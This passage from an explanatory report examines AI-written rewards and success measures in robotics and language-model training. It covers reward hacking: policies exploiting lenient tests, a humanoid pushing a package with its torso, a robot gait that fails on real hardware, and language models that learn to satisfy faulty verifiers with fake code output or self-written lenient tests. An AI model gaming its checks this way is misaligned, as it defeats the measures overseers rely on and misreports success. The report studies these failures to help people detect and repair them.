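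People inspected 155 of the generated tasks. In 13 (8%), the scene was wrong. For example, one task was to load paper into a printer whose tray could not move. In 6 (4%), the reward or the steps were wrong. One reward for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it, because GPT-4 had misunderstood which joint angle meant "folded".

The chair shows the difference between automating the reward and automating the measure. Suppose a person had written a correct measure, F, for the folded chair. The faulty reward would have scored zero, and the loop would have moved on to another candidate. If 4% of rewards were wrong and the errors were independent, two candidates in a row would both be wrong less than 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the mistake is in F. Every reward that trains the robot to fold the chair scores zero, the reward that trains it to unfold the chair best wins, and writing more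 candidates only makes the robot better at unfolding chairs. More computing power for the search would not lower the 4% error rate. RoboGen is in this second position because the reward also decides which attempt was best.

Wang, Xian and colleagues say that verifying learned skills on a large scale is still difficult, and suggest that models that can interpret images might help. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tried this on RoboGen and two similar systems. RoboGen's attempts scored well for completing their tasks, but its scenes matched their descriptions poorly. Chen and colleagues compared the models' scores with human ratings on only ten tasks. Of the three models that scored task completion, only GPT-4V's scores tracked the human ratings.

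### Separate tests, same author

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write a separate success test for every task. Starting from three example tasks, one model proposes a new task for a small simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another writes the simulated world, the reward and the success test. A model also judges whether the task is interesting enough to keep. If the trained robot passes the test, the task goes into an archive. If it fails, a model revises the world or the reward and the robot tries again, up to a fixed limit.

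Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is less open to reward hacking than the reward because the robot never trains on it. This is true within a single training run. A test for "run forward" can check whether the robot has passed a certain point, while the reward may need to encourage speed and a natural gait. But the test also determines when the model stops revising a task and which policies later tasks can start from. A test that is too lenient will pass robots that have not learned the task, and the system will build later training on their policies.

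In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the success tests 72.7% of the time. The disagreement rate of more than a quarter is far above the share of faulty rewards in RoboGen, but the two figures measure different things. The RoboGen figure comes from experts reading code, while the study participants judged how a trained robot behaved.

Newer systems check more before training. For *RoboLab* (2026), OpenAI's o1 generated 812 tasks, and a language model compared each instruction with the code that tests for success. It looked for mismatched objects, wrong spatial relations, and confusion between "all" and "any", and judged whether a typical robot could do the task. This review would probably catch a test that checks the wrong block, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that both models would make.

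A stronger check is to solve the task. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how agents built RoboUniverse-10K by turning videos of real demonstrations into 10,807 simulated environments. For each one, a coding agent writes the scene, a controller that performs the task, and a test. A second agent compares the simulation with the video, resets the scene and runs the controller again, which shows that at least one solution exists. This second agent also checks that the test rejects failed attempts and accepts valid solutions that differ from the demonstration. Human experts verified the 500 environments set aside for evaluation, while the 10,307 training environments relied on the automatic checks.

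Without a known solution, a low score is hard to interpret. In another project in the survey, Gym-Anything for Robotics, agents build a physical simulation, try to break it with legal robot movements, and then write tasks and tests for it. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each failed all 25 test tasks, though they solved some of the easier training tasks. The test tasks may be very hard, but an impossible task or a broken test would also produce a score of zero.

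A flawed environment can also make a correct test worthless. Qin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained a gear-insertion policy in three simulated copies of the same real scene, each built by a different system. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 13 of 30 trials before this training, 28 after training in the best copy, and 12 after training in the worst. The researchers attributed the worst result to missing gear teeth and incorrect shaft spacing in that copy. They could tell which copy worked better for training because they counted successes with real gears.

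Some systems invent practice tasks but don't control the final test. In RALLY, also in the survey, one agent studies another's control program and changes the scene to expose its weaknesses, while keeping the original goal. This raised average success on held-out variations of an existing benchmark by 17.7 percentage points. In a second mode, the first agent also writes new goals and success conditions. Qin and colleagues warn that a curriculum tuned to the learner's own success signal can get easier without making the learner better, so they call for separate test tasks.

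The table shows where these systems fall on the list of five things a designer can hand over. None of them involves handing over the fourth, a rubric.

| System | What the AI writes or chooses | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, ARBO | Reward (1) | Task, simulator and F |
| ENPIRE | Reward code and most of the success measure (1, 2) | Task, labelled examples and required accuracy |
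| Eurekaverse | Environment (3) | Reward function and final test courses |
| RoboGen | Reward, which doubles as the measure; environment; goal (1, 2, 3, 5) | Robot and pool of starting objects |
| OMNI-EPIC | Reward, success measure, environment and goal (1, 2, 3, 5) | Robot, simulator and three example tasks |
| RoboLab | Success measure and task (2, 3) | Task categories |
| RoboUniverse-10K | Success measure and environment (2, 3) | Demonstrations and expert checks of 500 environments |
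| Gym-Anything for Robotics | Success measure and environment (2, 3) | Activity to simulate |
| RALLY | Environment, and in one mode also the measure and practice goals (2, 3, 5) | Held-out benchmark tasks |

### Is the measure the easy part?

For some tasks, this worry is exaggerated because writing F is simple once people know what they want. F only has to recognise success, while a reward has to guide a learner towards it, so a model that can write a good reward for such a task should manage F easily. For example, it is hard to go far wrong in timing how long a pole stays upright.

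Pouring is as clear a goal as most, yet a robot could satisfy F in Eureka's version without any water leaving the kettle. For Gym-Anything for Robotics, an agent wrote a much better test for pouring wine, which measures how much wine reaches the glass, whether any spills, and whether the robot puts the bottle back on its coaster. So a model can write a more careful test than people did, at least when the simulation includes the liquid, though a test catches spills only if someone thinks to check for them.

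For other tasks, the end state doesn't show how the robot got there. In one task from RoboWild, another benchmark in the survey, a robot has to get food pellets into a bowl by working a dispenser. A bowl with the right five pellets in it looks the same if the robot skipped the dispenser and tipped them in from the box, so the test has to record events during the attempt as well as the final state. A coding agent writes this test from a public specification, and a separate program checks it against private annotated cases. This method resembles ENPIRE's and, like it, can only catch the mistakes that the cases cover.

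Rules that seem obvious to the person who writes a test may not be obvious to anyone else. Embodied Playground is a benchmark of 100 robot tasks. In its Tower of Hanoi task, a program can make the right moves in the right order and still fail by nudging a ring out of place. GPT-6 Astra passed 13.8% of the time on its first valid attempt. When the benchmark's creators examined 645 failures, they found that the instructions had left a rule or threshold unclear in 574 of them (89%), though this may not have caused every one of those failures.

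The threshold can also depend on what the score is for. When Xiao and colleagues compared coding agents on Push-T, they enlarged the target region and accepted any angle within 10 degrees of the goal, so that small differences in precision would not decide the comparison. That was sensible for their purpose, but a factory that needed the block to fit into a slot would need a stricter threshold. A designer model could not determine which threshold was appropriate from the instruction to push the block into place.

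## What repeated selection does to an imperfect measure

Almost any F is wrong in some cases, and the damage depends on how the reward-design loop uses it. Training optimizes the policy to earn more of R, while the loop optimizes R so that the resulting policy scores higher on F.

If an exploit lowers F, as flipping the brick would, the loop drops the reward that produced it. The loop doesn't screen out exploits that leave F unchanged, and it favors those that raise F. In Eureka's kettle task, for example, F checks only the position of the spout. Suppose one reward trains the hands to pour, and they get the spout into place in 91% of trials. Another trains them to hold the kettle upright beside the bucket, which is easier, and they get the spout into place in 99%. The loop would keep the second reward, even though the hands never pour any water, and GPT-4 would write the next 16 candidates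 from it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score, and training moves towards whichever is easiest to produce.

F is under less optimization pressure than R. A policy receives a reward at every step, and millions of small changes push it towards whatever R rewards. F is used only to pick a winner from a list, which in Eureka had 400 entries per task. Simple arithmetic shows when picking from a list helps and when it backfires.

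### Random errors

Suppose that each candidate reward leads to a policy with a true value V, and that F reports V plus an error X:

measured score = V + X

Suppose value V and error X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a high score is, on average, half value and half error.

The best of 16 independent candidates has an expected score of about 2.50, of which 1.25 is value and 1.25 is error. The best of 400 has an expected score of about 4.20, with 2.10 of each. With errors like these, a larger search finds a better winner, but the winner's score also overstates its value by more. More selection therefore helps, as long as nobody mistakes the winner's score for its value.

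A more accurate F can replace a lot of searching. If the errors were typically twice as large, the best of 400 would have an expected value of 1.33, barely more than the best of 16 with the more accurate F.

In a real loop, some of the error is luck in training, and retraining with the winning reward, as Ma and colleagues did, exposes that part. If all the error in the example were luck, the best of 400 would score 2.10 on average after retraining, instead of 4.20. But retraining doesn't expose an error in F itself, because that error recurs in every run.

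Scoring each training run by its best moment adds another round of selection. In the drawer-opening experiments of Wu and colleagues, a schedule that smoothed the change from one reward to the next peaked at an average success score of 0.314 and finished at 0.036. A schedule with a longer warm-up peaked at only 0.233 but finished at 0.089. A loop that selected by peak score would have chosen the first schedule, even though it finished lower. Eight runs of each are too few to settle which schedule is better, but the ranking depends on when success is measured.

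### Exploits among the candidates

Now suppose that 0.5% of candidates produce an exploit that F scores as a success and ranks above every honest candidate. An exploit is worth the same as the average candidate, so its V is 0, and honest candidates have the same random errors as before. Any search that includes an exploit will select one, and the chance that n independent candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

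| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's expected value if exploits never occur | Winner's expected value if 0.5% are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (one Eureka round) | 8% | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 80 (one search) | 33% | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| 400 (five searches) | 87% | 2.10 | 0.28 |

With exploits in the pool, the winner's expected value peaks at about 1.25, near 40 candidates. Going from 80 candidates to 400 cuts the winner's expected value by three-quarters but raises the winning score, so anyone who watched only F would conclude that the larger search had worked better.

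The 0.5% is an invented figure, and a real one would be hard to measure because F doesn't reveal these exploits. Real candidates are also not independent, which can raise or lower the risk. Eureka writes each round from the previous winner, so an exploit that wins the first round will probably appear in many later candidates. ARBO's agent can read the definition of F, so it can find a gap more easily than it would by chance. But exploits may also cluster in a few tasks, which would lower the risk. If one task in 100 produces an exploit in half of its candidates and the other 99 never do, the overall rate is still 0.5%, but only about 1% of searches with 16 candidates would include an exploit, and larger searches would hardly change that.

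An exploit must also be able to outscore the policies that do the task as intended. Many robot measures are success rates, which can't exceed 100%, so on an easy task an exploit can at best tie with those policies. On a task where they succeed half the time, an exploit that is easy to perform can score much higher. The risk is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where automated search could also help most.

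### Why rare, huge errors are worse

The exploits in the table are rare but large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the tails determine what very strong selection achieves. In one version of the argument, value and error are independent, and selection keeps only candidates whose total score exceeds a threshold that rises without limit.

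- If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter, the expected value of the surviving candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. Selection has achieved nothing.
- If the tail of the error thins out fast enough, as it does for a bell curve, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the survivors rises without limit.

The reason is that very high scores tend to arise differently when errors are heavy-tailed. Under the bell curves of the earlier example, a score of 6 could come from a value of 3 and an error of 3, or from a value of 0 and an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely, so a high score is good evidence of high value. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error, so it gives almost no information about value.

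Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded measure prevents this kind of failure. A success rate is bounded, though an exploit can still reach the maximum. Speed and distance are unbounded, so a fault in the simulated physics could produce an enormous score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

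Strong selection can fail to find very good policies even when errors are light-tailed, if the size of the error depends on the policy's value. Suppose F is exactly right about very good and very bad policies but noisy about ordinary ones, whose value lies between −1 and 1. Although the errors average zero at every level of value, almost all of the highest scores come from ordinary policies with lucky errors, and stronger selection never raises the winner's expected value above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence matters in practice. They tested two models that score text for use in training, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, but earlier research had found that heavy optimization against such models makes the text worse.

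### Can a simpler measure be safe?

A designer might hope for an F that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse and colleagues made this idea precise by calling a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. An unhackable measure may give two policies the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

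Their main result covers the set of all stationary policies, which are rules that choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current situation. Over that set, a measure is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the situation and the action.

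The proof is short if a policy may also toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one plan or another throughout. Suppose that the measure and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. A coin toss between these two can give any score in between, depending on how the coin is weighted. Suppose some other policy has the same true reward as a mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy, but the same measured score as a mixture with a 60% chance. That policy ranks above the 50% mixture on the measure and below it on true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the measure ranks all policies as the true reward does.

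The result changes for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, as long as the policies don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable measure that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no plan that scores higher on this measure has a lower true reward. But if it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning just that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

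Both results apply to a reward-design loop. Training can vary a policy continuously, so R is almost certain to be hackable, and the loop deals with this by checking the trained policies against F. F has to rank only a finite list of policies, so it can be simpler than the true goal and still pick well, though the theorem doesn't establish whether a particular F will. A reward is hackable if some harmful change to the policy would look like an improvement, but training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. This is roughly how the loop uses R for training and F for validation.

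### A near miss that paid almost as well as a hit

In a small project for a Stanford course in 2025, two students tried to measure how well AI-written rewards match success. They had GPT-4o write rewards for a simulated robot arm, either in one attempt or through a loop modelled on Eureka. The arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target in one task, and push an object so that it slid to a target in the other.

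GPT-4o's first rewards for the two tasks differed in an important way:

pick-and-place reward = 1 if the distance to the target is below 0.05, and −distance otherwise

sliding reward = −distance − 0.01 × size of the action

An object 4 cm from the target counts as a success, while one 6 cm away doesn't. The pick-and-place reward gives these positions 1 and −0.06 at each step, while the sliding reward gives them −0.04 and −0.06, before a small penalty for moving the arm. In this simulator, the penalty for a full-strength command is 0.02, as large as the sliding reward's difference between the two positions. An episode's total also depends on how far the target was at the start, so a failed attempt at a near target could earn more than a successful attempt at a distant one.

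The first sliding reward led to a success rate of 14%, and the correlation between an episode's reward and its success was 0.28. After iteration, the success rate rose to 64% and the correlation to 0.87. This result favors the loop, because the fault in the first reward produced a low F and the loop found a reward without that fault.

The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loop selected on success. A reward that barely separates hits from misses tends to train policies that miss, so the loop is likely to select a reward that separates them well, which is what the correlation measures. The students also calculated each correlation from the behaviour of the policy trained on that reward, so the correlation could change with further training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this danger in its definition of reward hacking. A reward can correlate with the true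 goal under a starting policy, yet the policy that maximizes it can do worse on that goal than the starting policy did.

The first reward already worked fairly well on pick-and-place, and the students tried three ways to make the refined reward safer. They counted a jerk violation whenever the command to the arm changed too abruptly between steps.

| Pick-and-place | Success | Correlation of reward with success | Jerk violations |
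|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 37% | 0.88 | 31.8% |
| After iteration | 52% | 0.96 | 24.4% |
| Policy held close to one trained on success alone | 93% | 0.72 | 57.5% |
| Lowest of three rewards at each step | 4% | 0.97 | 0.0% |
| Penalties for rough motion | 3% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

A loop that selected only on success would choose the policy with a 93% success rate, without accounting for the rise in jerk violations from 24% to 58%. That could be the wrong choice if the object were fragile, as the students imagined it to be. The rise came from a technique meant to curb reward hacking, not from iteration. But on the sliding task, iteration did raise jerk violations, from 8.8% to 14.3%, even as excessively large commands became rarer.

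In the last two rows of the table, the rewards tracked success almost perfectly, but the arm learned almost nothing from them. Adding penalties to the reward worked much better on the sliding task, where success was 62% and jerk violations fell to 4.8%. The project covered two simulated tasks, and the students did not report how much results varied between repeated training runs, so small differences in their results mean little.

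### When training pushes on the measure itself

Language-model training often uses one verifier as both R and F, so the policy is optimized directly against the measure instead of the measure only being used to choose among a few hundred candidates. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

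Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study in the review, a model trained with the reward reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions.

Errors that follow a pattern have a different effect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so almost all answers earned the same reward and the model had little left to learn from. Its accuracy levelled off well below that of a model trained with a correct verifier. The sliding reward had a similar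 flaw, but in that case a separate F revealed it.

Egashira and colleagues then made the verifier stricter by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, apparently because training pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy reached 64.3%, because that word tends to open an ordinary worked solution.

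A verifier can also miss more wrong answers as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite one that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Testing a measure on early, clumsy attempts can therefore overstate how well it will judge skilled ones.

### Why the training record can't reveal the fault

A designer model that revises rewards relies on the training record, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that the record alone cannot, in general, reveal errors in the measure. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in one and some accepted answers wrong in the other. Training responds only to the verifier's decisions, so it produces the same records in both worlds, and no analysis of those records can tell the worlds apart. Someone who knows the subject could tell them apart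 by reading the answers, but would be using information from outside the record.

The proof assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. The same reasoning applies to Eureka's training summaries, which can show that a reward is bad at raising F but not that F itself is wrong.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

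They then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct, and changed the training updates to make the exploits the audits found less likely. With every accepted answer audited, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, and with only a quarter audited, 95.2% still were, so a modest amount of outside information helped a lot. Real training would probably gain less, because the task made exploits unusually easy to learn and the audits were never wrong.

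The outcome also depends on what share of accepted answers are exploits at the start. In a simpler simulation by the same researchers, training improved both reward and correctness when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. Exploits contribute to the learning signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly when that share is larger.

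### Predicting when an exploit will take over

A low rate of exploits at the start of training doesn't guarantee that they will stay rare for long. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models worked on programming problems that had a known loophole. In one version, a model could pass by writing its own lenient test. In another, it could pass by writing code that worked only for the example tests in the prompt. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were exploits. Some models that used the loophole more often at the start reached onset later than models that rarely used it at the start.

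Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probability that an attempt at each problem will produce a correct solution, an exploit, or anything else. At each step it draws attempts at random and then updates the probabilities, including those for other problems, because learning an exploit on one problem makes it more likely on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict the onset of exploits in a larger model under eight training plans not used in the fitting. The median onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Five real training runs under each plan gave a less accurate forecast, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

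Two of their findings are consistent with the effects of repeated selection. Onset could come earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit that training can then reinforce. Onset also came early when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions become scarce late in this sequence, so exploits have little competition. When they used the simulator to choose the order of problems, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

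A partly trained model's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what it will do later. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) introduces a score for how far a model has adopted the faulty reward as its target. Models that exploited the reward less than 5% of the time but had a high score later exploited it 37% of the time, compared with 25% for models that had started at between 15% and 30% but had a low score.

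Both forecasts depend on recognizing the exploit. Deng and colleagues labelled every attempt using a trusted set of hidden tests. Their simulator can predict when a known loophole will dominate, but it gives no warning of one that nobody has noticed.

### When iteration repairs an objective and when it hides the fault

Iteration repairs a fault that lowers F by more than the noise in F. The first sliding reward had such a fault, since its policies kept missing and F counted the misses. If a fault raises F, further iteration makes it worse and also harder to notice, because there is no low score that might prompt someone to investigate.

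Repair in the second case needs information from somewhere other than F. Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier for some training steps. Using it once every ten steps undid most of the damage from accepting near misses. With the "python" verifier, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing this took a correct verifier on every other step. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, for one repair method and under certain assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy.

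The outside check that takes the least work in a reward-design loop is to inspect the leading candidate and, if it is an exploit, discard it and inspect the next. Suppose this catches nine exploits in ten. In the earlier example with 400 candidates, the chance of ending up with an exploit falls from 87% to 18%. But inspection now helps decide which candidate wins, so it has become part of the measure, and a larger search is more likely to turn up an exploit that inspection misses. With 4,000 candidates, the chance is back to 87%.

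## What watching the robot reveals and what goes unnoticed

Inspection can remove an exploit only if the inspector recognises it, which is often easy with robots. Someone who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can watch a humanoid kick a package across the floor and see that this is the wrong way to deliver it, even if nobody has listed kicking as a forbidden behaviour. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* adds that people often work out what they want only by watching, because instructions in words are vague.

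A reward-design loop produces far more behaviour than anyone will watch. Eureka's experiments involved up to 11,600 policies, and three ten-second rollouts of each would make 97 hours of video. GPT-4 saw no video, and the numbers in its training summaries can be much the same whether a robot pushes a box or throws it. ARBO's agent also works from text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its records can miss unnatural movement. A person could watch the 29 winning policies in a quarter of an hour, but those policies would already have been selected using F.

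### When a person writes the feedback

In Eureka's experiment with a running humanoid, a person watched the robot and wrote feedback asking for a safer, steadier gait. Ma and colleagues then showed videos of the resulting runner and a faster one, in random order, to 20 people unfamiliar with the work, and most preferred the runner trained with the feedback. F didn't measure safety or steadiness, so a loop that selected on F would have discarded the reward that produced this gait.

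The experiment compared a single pair of runners, so it doesn't show how often people disagree with F. The viewers also only had to pick the gait they preferred, which is easier than spotting an exploit in a policy that looks competent.

### A gait that worked only in simulation

Watching matters most just before a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to prepare policies for that move. One policy had to make a small four-legged robot run at 2 metres per second, and another had to turn a cube with a robot hand.

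The method starts with Eureka's loop and adds an instruction about safety. The system then runs the resulting policy in simulators with altered friction, weight, motor strength and other properties, and records how far each can change before the policy fails. GPT-4 chooses a range for each property within those limits. Training then varies the physics within these ranges, a technique called domain randomization, so that the policy can cope with a world that differs from the simulator. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 choose 16 sets of ranges and tested the policies trained with every set on the real robots.

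| Real-robot test | Human design | DrEureka, average | DrEureka, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed (m/s) | 1.32 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| Distance covered on a 5 m track (m) | 4.17 | 4.64 | 5.00 |
| Cube rotation in 20 seconds (radians) | 3.24 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Time before dropping the cube (s, at most 20) | 20.0 | 16.3 | 20.0 |

The last column overstates DrEureka's performance, because the same trials were used to pick the best policy and to score it. On average, the four-legged robot ran 26% faster than with the human design, and the hand turned the cube 44% further but dropped it sooner. The best policy turned the cube 2.9 times as far as the human design, which the paper's introduction describes as nearly 300% more.

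Ma and colleagues then removed the safety instruction. To isolate its effect, they compared two running policies trained without any variation in the physics.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task and safety | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Task only | 1.83 | 0.00 |

Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. F had favoured this gait because of its speed. At each step F equals exp(−(speed − 2)² / 0.25), which is 0.89 at a steady 1.83 m/s and 0.70 at 1.70 m/s. Anyone watching the simulation could have seen the problem before the real robot fell.

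The safety instruction was quite specific. It gave a height for the torso (0.34 m) and asked for a level body and smooth leg movements within the limits of the joints. GPT-4 turned these requests into terms and multiplied them:

reward = speed × height × posture × joint limits × smoothness

When the reward terms are multiplied, extra speed can't make up for a very bad posture. A torso 10 cm too low, for example, cuts the whole reward to 61% of what it would otherwise be. The reward that GPT-4 wrote without the instruction had a term for speed and penalties for abrupt commands and body rotation. None of these depends on which parts of the robot touch the ground. So the improvement came from people who knew what a sound gait looks like and described it in advance, and GPT-4 translated their description into code.

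People also supplied knowledge for a new trick, walking on a yoga ball. The simulator modeled the ball as rigid, and people warned GPT-4 in the prompt that the real one was hollow and bouncy. In the lab, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, while a person held a horizontal leash in case it fell.

### Letting a model do the watching

Listing requirements in advance works only for faults that someone expects. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language judge, a model that watches rollouts and scores or describes them. Their system, RDA, aims for instruction alignment, meaning that the behaviour follows the whole instruction as well as reaching the right end state. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as both designer model and judge.

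1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks. For delivering a package there are seven, from standing upright to stopping the box within 10 cm of its destination.
2. It writes eight rewards for a humanoid task, or four for a simpler tabletop task. The system trains a policy on each reward and records three rollouts per policy.
3. For each rollout, GPT-5 receives images, the reward code and the values of the reward's parts. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
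4. The loop keeps the reward with the highest average score.
5. GPT-5 may reword one subtask to make it clearer. It then revises the reward to deal with the main failure, and the next round begins.

After five rounds, the loop returns the reward with the highest score from the judge, much as Eureka uses F to choose its best reward. The benchmark's own success test still affects training, because the prompt tells GPT-5 that every reward should include a large bonus for passing it.

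Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, both running on GPT-5, and with rewards written by the benchmarks' creators. They used 12 tabletop tasks, such as picking up and inserting objects, and four longer tasks for a humanoid robot.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
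| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the tabletop tasks, the judge made little difference. Only RDA managed to plug in a charger, and one task can shift a 12-task average by up to 0.08, so this task may account for much of the gap in alignment. Many of these tasks probably have few shortcuts, and a policy that reaches the end state has usually followed the instruction too.

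A humanoid has many more ways to reach an end state, and the gap in alignment was much larger on the humanoid tasks. RDA's success averaged 0.42 but varied widely between tasks. It solved the package task every time, so its success on the other three averaged only about 0.23. In one of them, a basketball layup, the rewards for catching the ball kept discouraging the robot from trying to throw it.

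### The package pushed with the torso

The package task shows what the judge adds. The humanoid has to walk to a box, put both hands on its rear face and push it smoothly to a target. In an early round, RDA's policy reached a success rate of 1.0, so a loop that measured only success would have had nothing left to improve. But the policy's alignment score was only 0.30. The robot was leaning on the box and pushing it with its torso.

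GPT-5 gave the hand-placement subtask 0.5, on the grounds that the robot leaned its upper body on the box and the reward's hand-contact values stayed low. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push. It also changed the reward:

forward reward = forward motion × the lower of the two hands' contact scores

A robot that pushes with one hand, or with neither hand near the box, now earns little for moving the box forward. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68, and the robot still delivered the package. Eureka's policy scored 0.28 for alignment, and the policy trained on the human-written reward scored 0.08. Both tended to kick or throw the package.

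The code for the new reward has a weakness that the video might not show. Its contact score measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, not whether the hand touches the box. A hand pressed against that point scores 0.98, and a hand hovering 5 cm behind it scores 0.77. A robot could push with its forearms, keep its hands close to the box and still collect much of the reward. To catch this, a judge would have to notice a 5 cm gap in the images, even though the reward values it receives as evidence would suggest fairly good contact.

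Selecting on the judge's average score can also favour a neat attempt over a completed one. In a worked example from the same task, the box stopped just short of the target and the rollout never passed the success test. GPT-5 still gave partial credit for most subtasks, including the last, for an average of 0.64. This may partly explain why RDA's success on the humanoid tasks was slightly lower than Eureka's.

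Lee and colleagues tested each part of their system on the package and charger tasks together. Eureka's average alignment was 0.31. Starting each round from the best policy so far raised it to 0.35. Adding the judge's analysis from watching the robot raised it to 0.82, which was most of the total improvement. Splitting the task into subtasks raised alignment only slightly, to 0.84, but increased success from 0.83 to 1.0.

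### Who checked the alignment scores

The alignment scores also came from a model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy four times each on a scale from 1 to 5. With three training runs, each task has 60 ratings, but they cover only 15 videos of three policies. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to check the model's scores against.

The scale is slightly unclear. The appendix describes dividing the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet the human-written reward got 0.08 on the package task. The team probably converted the ratings so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1. If so, RDA's 0.68 on the package task corresponds to 3.7 out of 5, a little below "mostly correct" in the rating guide.

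Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for the evaluation to reduce the risk of GPT-5 favouring its own work. This helps, but two models from one company may well miss the same faults. If neither can detect a small gap between a hand and a box, the loop will select policies with that fault and the evaluation will score them highly.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of problem is not serious. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of candidates per round from one to eight, GPT-4.1's average alignment score rose from 0.46 to 0.84. Giving GPT-5 more candidates to choose from therefore led to behaviour that another model also preferred. However, eight candidates in each of five rounds is a small search compared with Eureka's 400 candidates per task.

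### Testing the judges on real robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judge directly. They had 22 models score 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 (no progress) to 5 (everything done), then compared the scores with human-checked labels. The version of GPT-5 that RDA used was off by 0.81 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. The best result, 0.67, came from RoboReward 8B, a small model the team had trained for the task. For comparison, a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

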